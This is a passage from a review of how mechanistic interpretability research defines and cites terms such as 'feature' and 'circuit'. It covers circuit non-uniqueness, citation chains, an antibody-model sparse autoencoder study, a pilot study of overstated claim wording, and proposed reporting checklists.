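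They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the same network for neurons that could implement them. They counted a match only if changing an intermediate result in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total, so even a strict causal test couldn't determine which algorithm the network was using.

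When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do many tasks with the same weights.

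They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't check every subgraph of the whole network, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can be joined to any of these. Since the complete set of earlier layers is one such circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits.

These counts may make the problem look worse than it is. Some of the 85 circuits may be small variations on each other, because adding an idle neuron to a working circuit creates a new one. Méloux and colleagues also tested only for faithfulness, meaning whether a circuit works alone. A completeness test would reject circuits that leave out a working alternative elsewhere in the network, but it wouldn't help choose between hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit.

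The networks are also tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might not have the problem, but say someone would need to show why it goes away. The indirect object results suggest it doesn't go away completely, because the 13-head and 26-head circuits are both faithful.

Whether this matters depends on what the circuit is for. If researchers only want to predict or control a model's behaviour, any circuit that lets them do so may be good enough. If they want to know which algorithm the model runs, they need a reason to prefer one explanation over the others. Choosing the smallest circuit, the obvious rule, didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or testing it against several kinds of evidence.

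Non-uniqueness also makes it harder to compare models. Kong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and its retrained version had an edge overlap of 0.193 on the indirect object task, or about 324 shared edges out of each model's top 1,000. On an arithmetic puzzle, the overlap was 0.008, or about 16 edges. If one unchanged model can contain many different circuits for the same behaviour, a low overlap is weak evidence by itself that two models compute the answer differently. Kong and colleagues also found that important computation moved to earlier layers on the puzzle. This is stronger evidence because it held in both pairs of models they tested and for subgraphs of different sizes.

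### Warnings in the guides

The guides' definitions don't require a circuit to be unique, but a beginner who reads about "the" indirect object circuit could easily assume it is. The guides only partly warn against this.

Nanda warns that almost every part of a model contributes a little to any behaviour, and that researchers often measure a behaviour relative to some default, for example by comparing only the scores of "Mary" and "John". Miller and colleagues made a similar point about zeros and averages a year and a half later.

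Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others, which makes it hard to tell whether the pathway is sufficient. They also say that mechanistic explanations can be sensitive to modelling assumptions. They give these warnings before defining a circuit, but don't repeat them in the section with the definition or mention there that several circuits may fit equally well. In a later chapter, they propose a framework for evaluating mechanistic claims.

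In a table of techniques, Naseem warns that automated discovery depends on a threshold and may miss circuits spread widely through a model. Naseem calls activation patching the "gold standard" for causal attribution and lists the computation it requires as a limitation, but doesn't list that its results depend on how researchers do the patching.

The roadmap by Rai and colleagues is more useful in practice because it has beginners check a circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They can also follow Miller and colleagues' advice to describe the test precisely, test connections if the circuit consists of connections, and report the worst cases as well as the average.

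## How definitions spread, and what inconsistency costs

Most researchers take their definition of a feature or a circuit from earlier work and cite a source for it, so citations provide a rough record of how the definitions spread from web articles into surveys and applied research.

In their 2024 survey, Bereska and Gavves called features the "fundamental units of neural network representations", citing the comparison with cells in *Zoom In*. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka used the same phrase, in the singular, in November 2025. The match suggests borrowing, though both surveys could have drawn on a common source. In July 2026, Sawant and Krejčí made Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's survey their first reference and Naseem's their second. Their 58 references don't include *Zoom In*, so a student who started with their survey would have to find it through other documents.

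The forum guides are harder to place in this chain, because writers can cite a guide as good reading without adopting its definitions. Bereska and Gavves list seven earlier introductions that newcomers had to find on blogs and in lists. Nanda wrote three, Olah was lead author of another three, and Sharkey was lead author of the seventh. Nanda defines features as properties of the input, but Bereska and Gavves don't use that definition.

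### From a survey to antibodies

The last step, from survey to applied research, is easier to see. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), Haque, Turnbull and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of p-IgGen, a small language model that generates antibody sequences. They were looking for biological concepts, such as which gene segment a sequence came from.

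In their background section, they name "features, circuits and universality" as the three main ideas in the field and credit the survey by Rai and colleagues, whose roadmap has the same three parts. They cite other work for the individual definitions, crediting "feature" to a 2024 study of SAEs by Templeton and colleagues, and both "circuit" and "universality" to *Zoom In*.

Haque and colleagues first define features as human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode. In their methods section, a feature is instead an SAE latent that predicts a biological concept well enough. They measure this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two things: how many of the latent's detections are correct, and how many instances of the concept it finds. If a concept is present in a fraction π of the examples, a detector that always says "yes" gets

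F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

A latent counts as a feature if it beats the always-yes score by more than 0.2. For a concept present in a tenth of the examples, the always-yes score is 0.18, so the latent needs more than 0.38. For a concept present in half of them, it needs more than 0.87. Once a concept is present in two-thirds of the examples, the latent would need an impossible score above 1, so very common concepts can't have features under this rule, however well a latent tracks them. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that latents just below it probably still correlate meaningfully with a concept.

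The choice of definition also affects how to describe Haque and colleagues' main result. Latents from a standard type of SAE often matched a concept closely, but that didn't guarantee that they would work for steering the model. A second type, which orders its latents from general to specific, reliably gave latents that worked for steering but were harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant, so some of the latents that passed the F1 test might not be features by their definition. Haque and colleagues report both results clearly, but someone who heard only that SAEs had found "antibody features" wouldn't know whether those latents matched a concept closely, worked for steering, or both.

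### Which source gets the credit

The table lists the works that six papers credit for their definitions. Most were mentioned earlier. The others are a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues on visualising features, a 2020 article by Cammarata and colleagues on circuits, a 2024 paper by Bhaskar and colleagues that Kong and colleagues cite for circuit analysis, and two 2025 papers, one by Geiger and colleagues and one by Mueller and colleagues.

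| Paper | Term | Definition | Source credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | Feature | A unit that can't be decomposed into simpler independent factors | Olah 2020 for the comparison with cells, Engels 2024 for irreducibility |
| Haque and colleagues | Feature | A human-interpretable property that activations encode | Templeton 2024 |
| Naseem | Feature | A direction that corresponds to an interpretable concept | Olah 2017 |
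| Joshi and colleagues | Feature | Any subspace | Geiger 2025, Mueller 2025 |
| Barez and colleagues | Feature | A geometric structure that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it | None, their own wording |
| Haque and colleagues | Circuit | How a model extracts features and uses them to influence its output | Olah 2020 |
| Naseem | Circuit | A subgraph that implements an algorithmic function | Cammarata 2020, Olah 2020 |
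| Kong and colleagues | Circuit | A subgraph sufficient to produce a behaviour | Olah 2020, Bhaskar 2024 |
| Barez and colleagues | Circuit | A subgraph of components or features that contribute to a behaviour | Elhage 2021 |

Three of the four definitions of a circuit cite *Zoom In*, but no two of the definitions of a feature credit the same source.

Even when papers cite the same source, their definitions often go beyond it. Haque and colleagues stay fairly close to *Zoom In*, but Kong and colleagues also require a circuit to be sufficient for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues credit *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), but their definition is closer to the one Wang and colleagues gave in 2022. Their examples, directly below the definition, include query-key circuits, which are circuits in the narrower 2021 sense.

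The citations for "feature" are looser. Naseem cites the 2017 article for the idea that features are directions, but later describes it as a method for finding inputs that strongly activate particular neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also describes that line of work as finding individual units that match visual concepts. A neuron is one direction in activation space, so the 2017 research can illustrate Naseem's definition, but the definition covers many other directions. Haque and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues for the definition, but also for the promise of SAEs and for a steering technique.

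Some papers cite work that uses an idea instead of the work that introduced it. Sawant and Krejčí cite Elhage et al. for the transformer architecture, which Naseem and Barez et al. credit to Vaswani et al. (2017). Sawant and Krejčí also cite a 2025 paper on modular addition for the universality hypothesis, which *Zoom In* set out in 2020.

These six papers are a small sample chosen by hand. They show that credits differ, but not how often. To measure that, a citation study would need to take a random sample of papers and compare each definition with the source it cites, allowing for citations that only point to further reading. Finding out whether the differences confuse newcomers would take a survey of learners.

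### A pilot study of claim language

When terms are loose, a paper's wording may suggest more than its evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues tried to measure this in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. They chose papers from major conferences, journals, workshops and preprint servers to cover the main methods, including circuit discovery, SAEs and steering, but didn't use a formal sampling scheme.

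Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, read each paper, picked out its claims and gave each claim two scores. Both scores used Pearl's three levels of causality: 1 for association, 2 for intervention and 3 for counterfactuals. One score was for what the method could establish, and the other was for what the wording asserted. The gap between them was

gap = max(0, wording level − method level).

For example, a probe provides level 1 evidence. Saying that a property "is decodable" from a layer is also level 1 wording, so there is no gap. Saying that the model "encodes" the property is level 3 wording, so the gap is 2. Activation patching provides level 2 evidence, so calling the result "the circuit", which is level 3 wording, gives a gap of 1.

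| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% |

Of the 186 claims, 185 had a valid score, and 53.5 per cent of those had a gap (95 per cent confidence interval about 44 to 63 per cent). The rate was about 53 per cent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to be the reason. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64 per cent, and applied papers the lowest, at 35 per cent.

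To test the scoring, Joshi and colleagues gave the same claims and instructions to seven language models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.5 again. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had set a target of 0.6 in advance. The models reached 0.66 for the method scores but 0.56 for the wording scores. All seven gave the same method score to 70 per cent of the claims and the same wording score to 34 per cent.

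The overall result also depends heavily on which model does the scoring. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34 per cent of the claims and Mistral Large in 66 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 found one in 42 per cent when it worked from a single fixed prompt, well below the 53.5 per cent from the original session, where it could search for papers and had human oversight. The confidence interval doesn't cover this variation, because it reflects only which papers were sampled. When Joshi and colleagues excluded 12 gaps that came only from conventional wording, such as "the" in "the circuit", the rate was 47 per cent.

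Their scoring instructions also conflict with the checklist for researchers in the same appendix. The instructions put "encodes" at level 3, but the checklist puts "X encodes Y" at level 1. Someone who trained a probe and wrote that a model "encodes" plurals would have the largest possible gap by the instructions and none by the checklist. Interchange interventions, which swap part of an activation between two inputs, are also level 2 in the instructions but level 3 in the checklist. If researchers writing about precise language can give one verb two meanings, other authors probably do too.

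The study is more about the verbs used around "feature" and "circuit" than about those terms themselves. It doesn't compare papers that define their terms with papers that don't, so it can't show that inconsistent definitions lead to overstated claims. It also doesn't test whether readers are misled. Joshi and colleagues gave a claim that a model "may encode" something the same score as a claim that it does, because they wanted to measure what a reader skimming the paper might conclude.

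The models' disagreement may be the study's best evidence about terminology. Even with the same written instructions, they agreed much less often about what a sentence claims than about what a method can establish. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One paper in their sample described an algorithm in very strong language, but several groups have independently replicated its results.

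### When one label covers different findings

The pilot study doesn't measure what happens when researchers try to compare results. Joshi and colleagues discuss that problem separately, using a feature for honesty as an example. Suppose a researcher collects honest and dishonest statements and finds a direction that separates them. If the honest statements also happen to be more formal, the researcher can't tell from these examples whether the direction represents honesty or formality.

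A second researcher might use statements that are all equally formal, find a different direction and also call it "the honesty feature". If steering works with one direction and fails with the other, the two papers will seem to contradict each other, although the researchers may have studied different things. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating the label as a fact about the direction and the examples together. They also recommend testing the direction on other sets of examples in which honesty and formality don't occur together.

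More generally, they argue that researchers should state the exact quantity they are trying to measure, which statisticians call the estimand. For example, one study of "the French feature" could measure a probe's accuracy, while another measures how much a model's answers change after someone edits the activation. Their results could be very different without contradicting each other.

### Agree on terms now, or wait

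Examples like these support the case for shared definitions. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state claims in the language of causal inference so that others can compare them across methods. Bereska and Gavves call for clearer concepts and common standards. Barez and colleagues want to separate disagreements about what researchers have shown from disagreements about words, which is hard when each paper uses the same words differently.

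The case for waiting appears mostly in passing remarks, such as Elhage and colleagues' caution in 2022 about settling on a definition of a feature too early. Bereska and Gavves call the concept of a feature "central yet elusive" and say this reflects the field's "pre-paradigmatic state", meaning that researchers haven't yet agreed on its basic concepts and methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes approaches that try to explain different things, from single neurons and directions to circuits and the geometry of activity across many units. Agreeing on which of these to call features wouldn't show which ones a model uses.

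A standard could also discourage people from looking for anything outside it. Joshi and colleagues raise this objection to a framework by Barbiero and colleagues, which defines interpretability by the transformations that leave an explanation's meaning unchanged. If researchers favour transformations that make sense to people, they may overlook structure that the model uses. An official definition of a feature could have the same effect if it required every feature to be a direction or to have a human description.

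Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach seems to offer a way around the argument, because what researchers call their findings matters less if they judge a method by how well it does on a measurable task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over to another only if the method has identified something that matters in both. They point to probes trained on SAE latents that failed when the data changed. Researchers still have to say what they think they have found if they want to predict such failures.

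Each side is right about some of the words. The dispute over "feature" is partly about how models represent information, and new experiments could change the answer, so it makes sense to leave that definition open. Much of the variation in how "circuit" is used comes from choices that researchers can report, such as whether they included MLP layers and how they replaced activations. Verbs like "encodes" are the easiest to fix, because a researcher who has only trained a probe can write that the probe predicts the property, which requires no theory of features.

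### Boxes, symbols and stated assumptions

Definition boxes are the most visible remedy. They make a survey's terms easy to find, but also its inconsistencies. In their main text, Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Their box requires only that the concepts be distinct, but adds that changing the neuron's activation must affect behaviour associated with both. A neuron that responds strongly to both cats and cars meets the definition in the text, but researchers would have to intervene on it to know whether it meets the one in the box.

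Their box for mechanistic interpretability has the opposite problem. It covers studies that examine a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, but omits the interventions that the survey's introduction requires. The box for superposition first says that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, then that it encodes many more. Three features in two dimensions would meet the first condition but hardly the second. These are small slips in a very long survey, but people often read a definition box on its own.

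Some authors define a term only for their own paper. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) defines "Feature (in this paper)" in its appendix of terms as any component that meaningfully represents a model's internals in a way people can understand. Readers can tell from the label not to assume the same meaning elsewhere, but they have to decide for themselves what "meaningfully" means. Kong and colleagues more specifically define a neuron as a single coordinate of the residual stream, which isn't the strict sense of the word. They point out that such coordinates have no special status, and interpret their results only for broad categories of neurons. Readers who prefer the strict sense can still tell exactly what Kong and colleagues measured.

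Notation tables help readers follow the equations in one document, but the same symbols mean different things in others. Barez and colleagues use φ for a feature, while Joshi and colleagues use it for a function that converts activations into a new set of coordinates. The letter x stands for the model's input in both of those papers, for the model's activations in Haque and colleagues' SAE equations, and for a list of feature strengths in the toy model that Bereska and Gavves describe. A newcomer who copies an equation from one paper into notes on another could easily misread it.

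The most useful remedy is to state what each method assumes and what its results can support. Barez and colleagues do this for the methods in their survey, so readers can compare two methods even if the original papers use different terms. Joshi and colleagues' checklist applies the same idea to individual results. It asks researchers for:

- the quantity they measured
- the level of evidence their method provides
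- the level their claim needs
- whether the two match
- the alternative explanations they haven't ruled out
- what they varied to test the result
- where the result applies

A researcher who trained a probe to detect French could report its accuracy on one layer of GPT-2 Small and say that the result is an association. They could add that the probe might be detecting accented letters, that they repeated the test with different texts, and that the result applies only to news articles. A reader could judge the result without knowing how the researcher defines "feature".

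The checklist takes more work than a definition box, and it relies on researchers to judge their own evidence. The pilot study didn't test whether using it makes claims more accurate. Some authors could complete the checklist in a trial that tests whether readers understand their findings better, but Joshi and colleagues would first need to decide which level "encodes" belongs to.
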